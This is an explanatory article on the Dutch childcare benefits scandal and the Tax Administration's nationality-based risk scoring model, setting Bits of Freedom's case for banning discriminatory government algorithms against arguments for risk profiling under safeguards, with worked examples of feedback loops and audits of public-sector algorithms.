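# Evelyn Austin on government algorithms after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

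## Evelyn Austin and the childcare benefits scandal

Evelyn Austin is the executive director of Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation in Amsterdam that campaigns for privacy and freedom of communication. Austin took over on 23 September 2019, during the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*). The Dutch Tax Administration, which also ran the benefits system, had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit. One of its tools was an algorithm that scored each application's risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch have argued ever since about whether the state may use such systems to decide whom to check.

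Austin joined Bits of Freedom in 2014, according to the biography published with its English newsletter, and as director is responsible for strategy, staff and daily operations. The organisation's announcement of the appointment, *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019), describes Austin as a "movement builder" who had run three editions of the Big Brother Awards, its prizes for violations of digital rights. Most of the other campaigning it lists concerned platforms: YouTube's suspensions of the women's rights group Women on Waves, and Facebook's statements to parliament about election manipulation. Government algorithms moved up the agenda soon afterwards, when a court halted SyRI, a system that linked state databases to flag possible fraud, and the benefits scandal reached a crisis. CPDP's *Evelyn Austin*, a speaker's page from a privacy conference, gives the organisation's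 broader argument that careless use of data leads to the "codification, concealment and recurrence of discrimination".

Few texts about government algorithms carry Austin's own name. Signed pieces and press quotations give Austin's own words, and Bits of Freedom also presents its monthly English newsletter as Austin's. Most of the rest is unsigned. EDRi's *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021), in which Bits of Freedom demanded a ban on discriminatory algorithms, has "Bits of Freedom" as its byline. It is good evidence of the organisation's position under Austin's direction, but it doesn't show who chose the words. Statements from the Big Brother Awards could also be misattributed to Austin, because an expert jury picks one of the winners and an online vote picks another. Bits of Freedom's *Expertprijs Big Brother Awards 2025* (2026), which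 lists the Tax Administration as a nominee for using algorithms unlawfully, is a jury report and not in Austin's words.

### How a small error became a large debt

The childcare benefit dates from 2005. Parents who work or study pay a registered childcare provider, and the state refunds part of the cost. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the algorithm and its setting, puts the refund at up to 96% for low-income households and 33.3% for high-income ones. The Tax Administration paid in advance and calculated the final entitlement afterwards, so some families would always have to pay something back.

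The problem was how much the Tax Administration reclaimed. It read the law as all or nothing, so a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for it to reclaim the entire benefit and stop all future benefit. For example, a hypothetical family with €12,000 in childcare costs and the maximum refund would receive €11,520 from the state and owe €480 itself. If the parents paid only €300 of their share, they would be €180 short, and the Tax Administration would demand the full €11,520. Poorer families faced larger demands because they had received more.

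Officials could also label a parent a fraudster for even a slight error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the Tax Administration added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without investigating. Parents with that finding lost the right to repay in instalments. The family in the example would have crossed both thresholds.

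Families lost homes and jobs, and marriages broke up. Melissa Heikkila reported for POLITICO that Chermaine Leysner, a social work student with three children under six, got a bill for more than €100,000. Leysner thought it was a big mistake that would soon be resolved, but dealing with it took nine years. Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. People with an immigrant background and people on low incomes were disproportionately harmed.

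In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families. The affair became national news in 2018. In December 2019 parents who had asked for their own files received many pages of blacked-out text, and the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, resigned that month.

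Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. Its report of 17 December, *Unprecedented Injustice* (*Ongekend Onrecht*), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the Tax Administration. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. It also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

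### How many parents

Published totals differ because people counted different things at different times. A Bits of Freedom article from February 2021 gives a figure of more than 26,000 wrongly accused families. According to Amnesty, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021, and 19,000 had received compensation. A figure of 35,000 parents is also cited.

Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, reports that the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by 31 December 2025, out of 69,577 who applied. Sandra Palmen is the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, which compensates victims. This official count excludes the parents' children and former partners, who have their own schemes, and does not show how many of the parents the algorithm had flagged. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and have been awarded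 about €40,400 on average. The number of recognised parents could still change because around 360 assessments were unfinished and some 2,200 parents had objections pending over whether they were victims.

The number of victims is now disputed. In *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the news site NL Times summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. The recovery operation had recognised many parents as victims because it assumed that the Tax Administration had stopped their benefit without first writing to them. NRC's seven sources said that many of these parents did get letters, and that state secretaries had blocked the use of records that would show this. Government auditors had since found those records accurate.

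Palmen called the story incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July. According to Palmen, the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. A missing reply was also not in itself a ground for recognition. It could support a finding that the Tax Administration had stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, but so could other evidence, and stopping it that way was only one of five criteria for bias against a parent. Palmen refused to reopen the files because the government had promised parents certainty. NRC's figure is therefore an insiders' estimate that is unlikely ever to be properly tested. The official figure is not quite the same as the number of people the state wronged, because it counts those recognised under deliberately generous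 rules.

### The risk classification model

In 2013 the Tax Administration began using a self-learning system, which it called the risk classification model, to score childcare benefit applications and renewals by how likely they were to be incorrect. Amnesty reconstructed how the model worked, largely from a July 2020 investigation by the Data Protection Authority, the Dutch privacy regulator.

Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the Tax Administration had classed as correct with past applications it had classed as incorrect. From these came several dozen risk factors, each with a weight. An application that met the criterion for a factor earned one or more points, and the points added up to a risk score. In symbols, the score is

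w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is 1 if the application meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight of that factor. The more a new application resembled earlier "incorrect" ones, the higher it scored. "Self-learning" means that the system could adjust its own workings in the light of new results, without a programmer writing the change.

The Tax Administration approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for manual review, and selection alone was enough to suspend the family's payments. The official could see that the system had selected the application but not why, which made the review a weaker safeguard. If officials had known that, say, the stated hours of childcare looked odd, they could have checked the hours. Instead, they had to search the application for anything wrong, and under the all-or-nothing rule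 there was often something to find.

One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model does not distinguish between a Moroccan and a German. Amnesty is plainly right. Its description of the scoring gives no weights, however, so one cannot work out from it how many parents would have escaped review if the model had ignored citizenship.

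Deleting the citizenship factor would not necessarily have solved the problem either, because a model can still use proxies, which are seemingly neutral characteristics that correlate with protected ones. In a city where people of different ethnic origins live in different districts, for example, postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin. A model without access to nationality can learn to give points for certain postcodes, and mostly the same people end up under review.

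A model that learns from the results of its own checks can also make a skewed selection worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same error rate, 10%. An early selection sends 300 applications from group A to review and 100 from group B, and officials find 30 errors in A and 10 in B. If the system records every unchecked application as correct, its records show an error rate of 3% for A and 1% for B. A model trained on those records will give group A higher risk scores. If the next 400 checks go to the applications with the highest scores, they may all go to A, where officials will find about 40 more errors, while finding none in B. Group A looks riskier after each round, even though both groups make errors at the same rate.

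The loop in this example depends on counting unchecked applications as correct. If the model had been trained only on reviewed applications, the rate in its data would have been 10% for both groups, provided that officials judged both equally strictly. Amnesty establishes that the model learned from earlier classifications and that low scores led to automatic approval. A loop can form under these conditions, but Amnesty's description of the design does not specify how the developers treated unchecked applications. The design therefore likely produced a feedback loop, but nobody has measured its size in this case.

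### The law, the officials and the courts

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute the whole affair to a racist algorithm. The dates support this view. The crackdown on benefit fraud began in 2011 and Leysner's demand arrived in 2012, both before the model was introduced in 2013.

Some later cases also began without a risk score. The Ombudsman's 232 families came under suspicion because they were clients of a single childminding agency. Officials also searched their databases by nationality on their own initiative. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". None of this required an algorithm, and the citizenship factor in the model looks like the same assumption about nationality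 in another form.

The Tax Administration also had a financial reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was sound, because it had to show that its new methods of fraud detection paid for themselves. The courts might have stopped this, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

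A rough way to divide the blame is to change one element at a time. With a perfectly fair selection and the same repayment rule, the Tax Administration would still have ruined families over missing signatures, though the families would have been more representative. With the same skewed selection and a proportionate rule, the parents in the earlier example would have faced an unjustified check and perhaps a few months without benefit, then repaid an amount proportionate to their €180 shortfall. The model helped determine which families got into trouble, but the severity depended mostly on the law and on the officials and judges who applied it. This division is imperfect because payments stopped as soon as a family was selected, and a family on a low income may not be able to wait for a correction.

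On 7 December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The Tax Administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it did not need to assess benefits and should have deleted in January 2014. In May 2018 its systems still held such records on about 1.4 million people. It had also used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the risk classification model, and had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud. The regulator found all three practices unlawful and the last two discriminatory as well. Because the fine was based on data protection law, it covered the selection of parents but not the size of the debts that followed.

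## The case for banning discriminatory algorithms

In a statement of 10 February 2021, Bits of Freedom called for accountability, a ban on discriminatory algorithms and legislation on AI, with "red lines" at European level. It was asking for new rules ten months before the Tax Administration was fined for breaking existing ones. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, published the statement in English. The cabinet had resigned less than a month earlier, but a general election was due in March anyway, and Bits of Freedom wrote that many people saw the resignation as "merely symbolic".

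Politicians discussing the scandal agreed that "the system" had made many mistakes. Bits of Freedom thought so too, but objected that the system "doesn't operate of its own accord". People had programmed the algorithms and decided to use nationality. If everyone blames the system, no official or minister has to answer for that decision, and the next agency can repeat it. Bits of Freedom said the marker was dual nationality, but the risk classification model actually scored applicants on whether they were Dutch. The argument still holds, because someone would have had to choose either criterion.

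Other public bodies were already making similar choices. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NOS and its regional partners. Four of the municipalities drew up risk profiles of people on social assistance to decide whose files to investigate; one of them did so as an experiment. Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom told NOS that municipalities mean well, but "it is difficult to rule out discrimination completely".

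### The argument in steps

That people chose the criteria is a good reason to hold them to account. It isn't yet a reason for a ban, because people who chose badly could choose better next time. The case for a ban needs further premises, which Bits of Freedom supplied over the following years. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People decide which characteristics a risk model uses and what it looks for. (Factual)
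2. The data reflect earlier unequal treatment, so a model can discriminate even if nobody intends it, and its users cannot reliably rule that out. (Factual)
3. When a model discriminates, the people it selects pay for it, and the organisation that chose the model usually does not. (Factual)
4. The state may not treat people as suspects because of their origin, or expose them to that risk for the sake of efficiency. (Moral)
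5. The state therefore has to be able to show that a model does not discriminate. (Moral)
6. Where it cannot show this, it may not use the model. (Conclusion)

Much of this comes from a paper that Benaissa signed and sent to the Data Protection Authority in June 2023. Bits of Freedom (2023) gave the example of crime figures in which migrant groups are overrepresented. If ethnic profiling by the police helped produce those figures, a model trained on them will send officers back to the same groups, and the result will look objective. Bits of Freedom also complained that organisations gain by taking risks while citizens bear the consequences. The argument about the burden of proof comes from *Data justice*, a page on the organisation's policy work, where it says governments "should always be able to demonstrate" that their data and algorithms do not lead to discrimination.

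The claim about human choice is hard to dispute for nationality, which the Tax Administration added on purpose. It is less obvious for a self-learning model, which can pick up a proxy no developer thought of. Even then, people chose to train the model on old cases and to act on its scores.

The case for a ban depends mostly on the claim that nobody can reliably rule out discrimination, which is also its weakest factual premise. Benaissa said only that this is difficult. In *AVG Onderzoek*, a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities for Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) leaves open whether developers can remove human bias from the data. Bagchi also concedes that prejudice is harder to check in people than in an algorithm. This is a problem for anyone who wants a ban, because officials would then have to select people in some other way, and they singled out applicants with Ghanaian nationality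 without using a model.

The argument therefore needs an alternative that is fairer than both the model and the official's hunch. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2024), an issue of the newsletter that the organisation presents as Austin's, points to one. After the education minister apologised for discrimination in checks on student grants, the ministry temporarily switched to random sampling, and the newsletter urged the minister's colleagues to "take note". When everyone in a group has the same chance of selection, there is no criterion to discriminate by, but officials may find fewer errors for the same number of checks.

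Someone could accept all the factual premises and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a model halves the number of honest people the state investigates, but selects a slightly larger share of one ethnic group than of another. An official who considers only the total harm might keep the model. Under Bits of Freedom's moral premises, the official may not keep it, because a benefit to the majority cannot justify unequal treatment of a minority. Bits of Freedom's *We are not our data* (2026), an unsigned essay mostly about centralised government records, makes the same objection to a state that "prioritizes efficiency for the majority". This is the main moral disagreement, and better testing of algorithms would not settle it.

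### What the ban would cover

Bits of Freedom did not define "discriminatory algorithms" in 2021. On the narrowest reading, a ban would prohibit the use of criteria such as nationality or ethnic origin. Almost three years later, Amnesty International (2023) criticised the government because it had still not ruled out using origin in risk models. A ban on such criteria is easy to state and fairly easy to check. It would have removed the citizenship factor from the risk classification model, but not any proxies for it.

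In the 2023 paper, Bits of Freedom went further and asked the European Union to prohibit, in its AI Act, applications that seriously threaten human rights. It also held that decisions must always be transparent, explainable and open to checking, and that a technology that does not allow this is unsuitable. The risk classification model would have failed that test even without the citizenship factor, because reviewing officials could not see the reasons for a selection.

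Read most broadly, a ban on discriminatory algorithms would cover all risk profiling in welfare. Bagchi comes closest to arguing for this, writing that risk profiling always involves unequal treatment because its purpose is to distinguish between people. But Bagchi sees a problem only when the distinction rests on a protected characteristic (direct discrimination) or when the profile picks out one group more often without mentioning that group (indirect discrimination). The study recommends that municipalities test whether an algorithm is necessary and proportionate and be required to register those with a large impact, but it does not recommend that they stop profiling altogether. The organisation's policy page describes data and algorithms as potentially "powerful tools in promoting a just society".

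Together, these texts best fit the middle reading, a ban on systems that the government cannot explain or cannot show to be free of discrimination. How many systems this would allow depends on what counts as discrimination. For example, a municipality might check every self-employed applicant because fluctuating incomes lead to more errors. If 200 of 1,000 applicants in one ethnic group are self-employed and 100 of 1,000 in another, it checks 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, even if it has never recorded anyone's origin. By Bagchi's definition this is indirect discrimination. Dutch equal treatment law allows such a difference if there is an objective justification, so a ban on everything in the definition would go further than the present law. Few profiles select all groups at exactly the same rate, so a strict version of the middle reading would come close to a total ban in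 practice.

Discrimination is already illegal, but the Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration only years after parents had lost their benefits. A ban with a burden of proof would have stopped the model before it scored anyone. This only works if somebody enforces the ban, and Bits of Freedom's own evidence is discouraging. In its 2023 paper, Bits of Freedom complains that municipalities carried on with systems similar to SyRI after the court had halted SyRI. Bagchi cites a report by the investigative news site Follow the Money that the municipality of Breda continued a search for fraud in poor neighbourhoods even though it knew the search had no legal basis. Such bodies may well ignore a new ban too, which is presumably why Bits of Freedom keeps asking for penalties as well.

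### From the 2024 update to the municipal study

By March 2024, the demand for accountability seemed no closer to being met. A second parliamentary committee of inquiry had just reported on the causes of the scandal. Its "most dire conclusion", as the newsletter put it, was that the committee had seen no substantial changes in government and another benefits scandal could happen at any moment. The committee's findings support Bits of Freedom's sense of urgency more than they support the ban. According to the newsletter's summary, the committee blamed an exaggerated fear of fraud, poor laws, unlawful conduct by agencies and weak courts. It wanted better funding for the bodies that protect citizens, including a budget of 100 million for the Data Protection Authority.

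The same issue has a better illustration of the argument. The Tax Administration had switched off a number of risk models because of privacy concerns, then quietly switched several back on. One of them still had no data protection impact assessment, the analysis of risks to people that European privacy law requires before high-risk processing. The finance minister said that the Tax Administration "accepts the risks". But if one of these models were wrong, the unjustified check or demand would fall on taxpayers, who had not agreed to the risk and mostly did not know about it.

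In May 2025 the organisation turned this into a programme for the next three years. Bits of Freedom's *Only social algorithms in the social domain* opens by reporting that the Tax Administration had used another system, the Risk Analysis Model, in breach of privacy law for twenty years. The "social domain" is the Dutch term for welfare, youth care and similar local services. Bits of Freedom wanted the government to stop discriminating through data "intentionally and unintentionally", a broader demand than the 2021 complaint, which concerned criteria that people had chosen. It announced research on municipal algorithms and a campaign to make municipalities stop using "unsafe" ones, but did not define "unsafe". It also wanted welfare organisations to have a say in the government's data policy because they know the problems of the people they support.

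Bagchi's study, dated November 2025, was the promised research. Bagchi asked the ten municipalities for their impact assessments of fraud detection and risk profiling algorithms, and could use documents from only four: Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht. The documents covered eleven applications, seven for finding violations and four for offering help. Bits of Freedom stresses in its English summary, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), that the most complex and invasive algorithms often target vulnerable groups, such as people on social assistance and teenagers. This finding is weaker than it looks, because Bagchi had asked only about algorithms in the social domain and in enforcement, so people on benefits were bound to feature heavily. A fair comparison would need to cover the whole municipality, including algorithms aimed at, say,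 companies and homeowners.

The study is more persuasive on whether municipalities need these algorithms. Amsterdam built a model to pick out social assistance applications for investigation, while its own documents recorded that applicants filled in 95% of the forms unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asks why the city did not deal with that first, since clearer applications might have made the model unnecessary. Groningen used an algorithm to search for people on benefits whose assets were above the legal limit. It accounted for 24% of the cases in which the municipality stopped, paused or adjusted a benefit. Bagchi writes "only" 24%, but the usual methods had missed those cases. Whether the gain is worth it depends on how many people Groningen investigated for nothing, and the study has no figure for that. Groningen's algorithm is also much easier to defend than one that infers risk from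 personal characteristics, because it directly checked a legal condition for the benefit.

Campaigners can point to at least one result. Amsterdam ended its Top400 programme by the end of 2025, according to Bits of Freedom's *Our highlights*. The programme was for young people the city thought likely to turn to crime, and it had used an algorithm to predict who they were. In the *Preface* to its annual report, from May 2026, Bits of Freedom promised another year of research on algorithms in the social domain.

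### The Big Brother Awards and Austin's own words

In early 2026 the Tax Administration won the expert prize at the Big Brother Awards. According to Bits of Freedom's nomination report, *Nominaties Big Brother Awards 2025* (7 January 2026), the Tax Administration used about a hundred algorithms, many of them for risk profiling, and half did not meet the legal requirements. It had failed to assess risks in advance and to document what it did with personal data, so nobody could check the algorithms for discrimination. Bits of Freedom wanted the regulator to punish the Tax Administration instead of asking it for a plan.

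The four jurors went further in their report, which Bits of Freedom published. They wrote that the Tax Administration's algorithms demonstrably select people without a migration background less often. They called this institutional racism and thought that the continued use of such algorithms looked like bad intent. The nomination report does not establish that much, because missing documents prove a breach of the law but not that an algorithm discriminates. Bits of Freedom's argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, however. If the state carries the burden of proof, it cannot meet that burden with an algorithm that nobody can check.

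Austin's quoted words at the awards were about the National Police, which won the public prize for visiting demonstrators at home without a legal basis. Bits of Freedom's *The National Police and the Dutch Tax Administration win the twentieth edition* quotes Austin as calling the police's "lack of awareness about this unequal power relationship" appalling. The unsigned nomination report contains almost the same sentence and adds that the police may have been using their position deliberately. So Austin may not have written the line, but did put it forward under Austin's name.

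Austin's signed writing also tends to be more about power than welfare. The recent newsletter forewords that Bits of Freedom credits to "Evelyn" are about police restraint and loneliness. A July 2025 blog post about the American data company Palantir is closer to the subject. It appears to be Austin's foreword listed in English as "The Reality of Data Abuse", although PONT Data&Privacy's *Palantir's data hunger, and why it also affects the Netherlands* (2025) names only Bits of Freedom as its source. Its concern is that large-scale data sharing gives companies and governments power they can abuse, which is broader than discrimination by a single model.

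The remark about the police still suggests how Austin reasons about the state. The police said they visited demonstrators to help protests run smoothly. Austin judged the visits by their effect on the demonstrators, who may find them intimidating and decide not to demonstrate again.

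## The case for keeping risk profiling under safeguards

An agency that cannot check everyone has to choose whom to check, with or without an algorithm. People who would keep risk profiling base their case on this, and they don't have to defend the risk classification model to make it. They only have to hold that a well-tested profile finds more errors than random checks do, that it troubles fewer honest people, and that an agency can find and reduce the profile's bias.

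Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that now runs the benefits, serves about 5.9 million households and processes some 55 million changes a year, according to its algorithm policy, *Visie op algoritmische systemen*. If each change took an official five minutes, the work would fill roughly 3,000 full-time jobs.

The volume of decisions is a good argument for automation, but not yet for profiling. A program that calculates a household's benefit from its income applies the same rule to everybody, whereas a risk profile estimates who is more likely to have made an error. Dienst Toeslagen automates most decisions, but its policy bases supervision on random sampling and forbids complex self-learning systems as a basis for decisions with legal effects. Although it has the strongest argument from volume, the agency has decided, at least on paper, that volume does not require a risk score.

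The argument for profiling has to be about the checks themselves. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a review of nine government algorithms by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that the benefits agency needed more people to check applications after it switched off its risk classification model in July 2020. Until then, officials had reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The efficiency argument depends on how many more errors the model found than a random selection would have, which the Court of Audit did not report.

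### What better targeting could gain

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100,000 claims and has the staff to check 2,000. In every group of claimants, 5% of claims are wrong. If the agency picks claims at random, it finds about 100 errors and investigates about 1,900 people whose claims are correct. If it uses a model with a hit rate of 15% (the share of selected claims that are wrong), it finds about 300 errors and investigates about 200 fewer people whose claims are correct.

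Now suppose that 60% of those 1,700 people belong to a minority that makes up 20% of claimants. The model then flags 1,020 of the minority's 19,000 correct claimants, about 5.4%, and 680 of the 76,000 correct claimants in the majority, or 0.9%. A minority claimant who made no error is six times as likely to face an investigation, although the minority is no more likely to make errors. Random sampling would investigate 2% of the correct claimants in each group. Compared with that, the model leads to 840 fewer investigations of correct claimants in the majority and 640 more in the minority.

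Supporters of profiling can reply that an agency choosing claims at random would have to check 6,000 of them to find 300 errors, and would investigate 6% of the correct claimants in both groups. Even the minority would then be slightly better off with the biased model. But this argument only works if the agency has to find 300 errors. If it has a fixed number of inspectors, as the benefits agency did, it should compare 2,000 checks chosen by the model with 2,000 chosen at random, and in that comparison the minority is worse off with the model.

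The best case for safeguards is a model that the agency has repaired. Say it removes the criteria behind the disparity, and the hit rate drops from 15% to 12%:

| Method | Errors found | Correct claimants investigated | Share of the minority's correct claimants | Share of other correct claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2,000 checks | 100 | 1,900 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Biased model, 2,000 checks | 300 | 1,700 | 5.4% | 0.9% |
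| Random, 6,000 checks | 300 | 5,700 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Repaired model, 2,000 checks | 240 | 1,760 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The repaired model is better for everyone than 2,000 random checks. If real agencies could build it, a total ban on profiling would leave honest people in both groups slightly worse off. But to know they had built it, agencies would need a random sample to compare its hit rate against and a way to find out which group each claimant belongs to.

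The example also assumes that finding errors is good. Under the all-or-nothing rule in the childcare benefits scandal, a model that found three times as many missing signatures would have ruined three times as many families. Efficient selection is worthwhile only if the state responds proportionately to the errors it finds.

### Why nobody can promise zero discrimination

After the scandal, MP Koekkoek proposed that the government stop using any system that it could not guarantee was free of discrimination. The proposal was close to the stricter versions of the ban that Bits of Freedom wanted. The Rathenau Instituut, which advises parliament on technology, answered in its 2022 briefing *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* that agencies cannot give such a guarantee.

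People can disagree about which distinctions are objectively justified under the law. Researchers have developed statistical measures of fairness, but these can conflict.

Suppose 10% of one group's claims are wrong and 5% of another's. A model that flagged every wrong claim and no correct one would select 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. It would be fair by a measure that compares how often people with correct claims are checked, since none would be in either group, but unfair by a measure that compares the share of each group selected. The agency could equalise the shares only by ignoring errors in the first group or investigating people with correct claims in the second. Rathenau holds that neither measure is more correct, so the choice is political and parliament should debate it.

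The other reason is technical. An agency can test a learning system for proxies, but removing one doesn't stop the system from learning another later. Testing may also require data such as ethnic origin, which agencies often don't have and aren't free to collect at will. Rathenau concludes that safeguards can reduce the risk but not remove it, and that politicians have to decide how much to accept.

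Bits of Freedom could agree with nearly all of this. Its own argument assumes that nobody can rule out discrimination, and the two organisations differ over what follows. Rathenau itself says that a politician who wants a guarantee against discrimination will have to do without learning algorithms, and that an agency can fall back on random sampling. That may mean a lower chance of catching fraud, or more staff. But Rathenau adds that it is often unclear how much more effective profiling is, and that people who call random sampling expensive tend to forget that safeguards cost money too.

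The technical argument also applies to fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. It does not excuse an agency that uses a fixed list of rules, because such a list does not pick up new proxies by itself. The agency can examine every rule in advance and measure its effects afterwards. The Court of Audit makes the more optimistic point that an algorithm's outcomes can reveal bias, which its users can then correct. This is an advantage over an official's hunch, but only if the agency checks the outcomes for bias.

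### Rotterdam and the student grants agency

Rotterdam did not check its risk-profiling model carefully enough. From 2017 to 2021 the city used this machine-learning model to choose which people on social assistance to re-examine. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the outcomes could be biased, and Rotterdam stopped using the model. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, who had obtained the model and its training data, reported that it scored people on 315 characteristics and had been trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could all raise a person's score.

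Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that convenes panels of experts and others to judge difficult cases, used Rotterdam as a case study to develop norms for other municipalities. Its panel concluded in 2023 that algorithmic profiling is acceptable under strict conditions. The panel said a municipality should justify each characteristic by the purpose of the re-examination, and that it may use more characteristics to offer help than to find undue payments. Characteristics selected by an algorithm should meet stricter conditions than those chosen by experts. The municipality should also combine the algorithm with expert selection and random sampling to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops.

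The panel also wanted the algorithm to be explainable, and thought Rotterdam's training method was too complex to qualify. The leading Dutch proposal for keeping risk profiling would therefore have ruled out the best-known municipal example of it. Algorithm Audit and Bits of Freedom both reject Rotterdam's model, but they would disagree about a short, explainable profile that a municipality regularly compares with a random sample.

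The student grants agency, DUO, used a short profile but lacked the comparison. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who claimed it while living at home. Its profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. The profile was not self-learning and did not include nationality, yet DUO disproportionately selected students with a migration background. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority found the selection discriminatory because DUO had no objective justification for the criteria. The government announced compensation of €61 million for more than 10,000 students.

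This case suggests that simplicity is not a sufficient safeguard. An official could have explained the profile in a minute, yet it discriminated for about a decade. A comparison with a random sample could have exposed the pattern years earlier, so the case doesn't show that testing fails.

Bits of Freedom held up DUO's move to random sampling as an example to other ministries. The move removes the three criteria, but officials can still treat students differently after selecting them. DUO also loses any accuracy its profile added. That loss may be acceptable for a grant with a limited amount of money at stake. Random sampling would be harder to defend for large-scale VAT fraud, where a lower chance of detection could cost the state far more.

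### How nine algorithms scored

The Court of Audit's 2022 review is the broadest test of whether government bodies apply safeguards. The auditors examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and treated ethics as part of all four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element.

Three of the nine algorithms the Court of Audit examined passed. The driving licence agency used one to help judge whether people are medically fit to drive, and the fines agency used another to match number plates to names and addresses. The third sent municipalities signals for checking social assistance. The Court took these results as proof that algorithms can be used responsibly.

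That is true, but it is weak support for risk profiling. All three algorithms were technically simple. Two exchanged data and the third was a decision tree, so none was a learning model that ranks people by suspicion. The algorithm closest to the disputed kind was a risk model for subsidies to businesses that lost revenue during the coronavirus pandemic, and it failed.

The algorithm used on businesses' applications failed mainly on IT management, such as controlling who could change the system. In one respect it was much better than the risk classification model, because it showed the reviewing official what to look at, such as missing or contradictory data. But nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so the agency could not tell whether it was rejecting the right applications.

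The auditors deliberately chose algorithms with a large impact and a high chance of problems, and they warned against general conclusions, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of government algorithms are unsafe either. Their finding on bias is more useful here than the score. Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and they did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The case for profiling depends most on these checks, and in 2022 they were mostly missing from the algorithms that the auditors thought likely to have problems.

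### The letter about the Tax Administration

Three years later the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found much the same at the Tax Administration. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter of 8 August to the responsible state secretary, it expressed "serious concerns" about whether the Tax Administration could show an objective justification for its selection criteria. The Tax Administration was using more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the criteria were based on general experience or had no documented origin.

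The regulator sent the Tax Administration a list of questions, concluded from the answers that the justification was missing, and asked for a plan to test every tool. It had not tested the tools one by one and found that half of them discriminated, so the popular claim that half of about 100 algorithms are illegal goes further than its finding. The claim has some basis, though, because the regulator holds that a government body must always justify its criteria in advance and be able to show that it did. It sets out this position in the annexes to its letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), and adds that experience does not count as justification, citing its own report on DUO.

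According to the annexes, general experience was the basis for 40% of the tools, and almost 15% had no recorded basis. The Tax Administration claimed a "scientific or legal" basis for nearly 30%, and statistical analysis for less than 10%. These categories are imprecise, because departments seem to have differed on whether to file an expert team's judgement under experience or science.

A tool in the undocumented half could therefore be defensible. An official might have decided years ago, from experience, to flag tax returns on which the salary differs from the employer's figure, and never written down why. That tool would count against the Tax Administration, although the regulator thinks that comparing returns with data from employers or banks can normally be justified. A tool in the documented half could still discriminate, since the Tax Administration had tested very few of its tools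 for bias.

Other safeguards were just as scarce. Fewer than 10% of the tools were part of a process with a data protection impact assessment, and none had a human rights impact assessment, a broader review of how a system may affect people's rights. More than 20% used protected characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality, which is not always wrong, because some tax rules depend on age. Few tools had used machine learning to set or weigh their criteria, so Rathenau's point about unpredictable learning systems cannot explain most of the gaps.

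The regulator considers automated risk selection without a specific law permissible under certain conditions, and it did not ask the Tax Administration to stop profiling. The agency must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, then check periodically whether it occurs anyway. Selection must not have serious consequences until a person has made a meaningful assessment, and it must not automatically cause other serious harm. People must also be able to know about the selection. The risk classification model would not have met these conditions, because selection alone was enough to suspend a family's payments.

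The regulator thinks an ordinary check is not normally a serious consequence, but being selected repeatedly may be. It gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high medical deductions. If a correction one year makes them more likely to be selected the next, they could face extra scrutiny more or less permanently.

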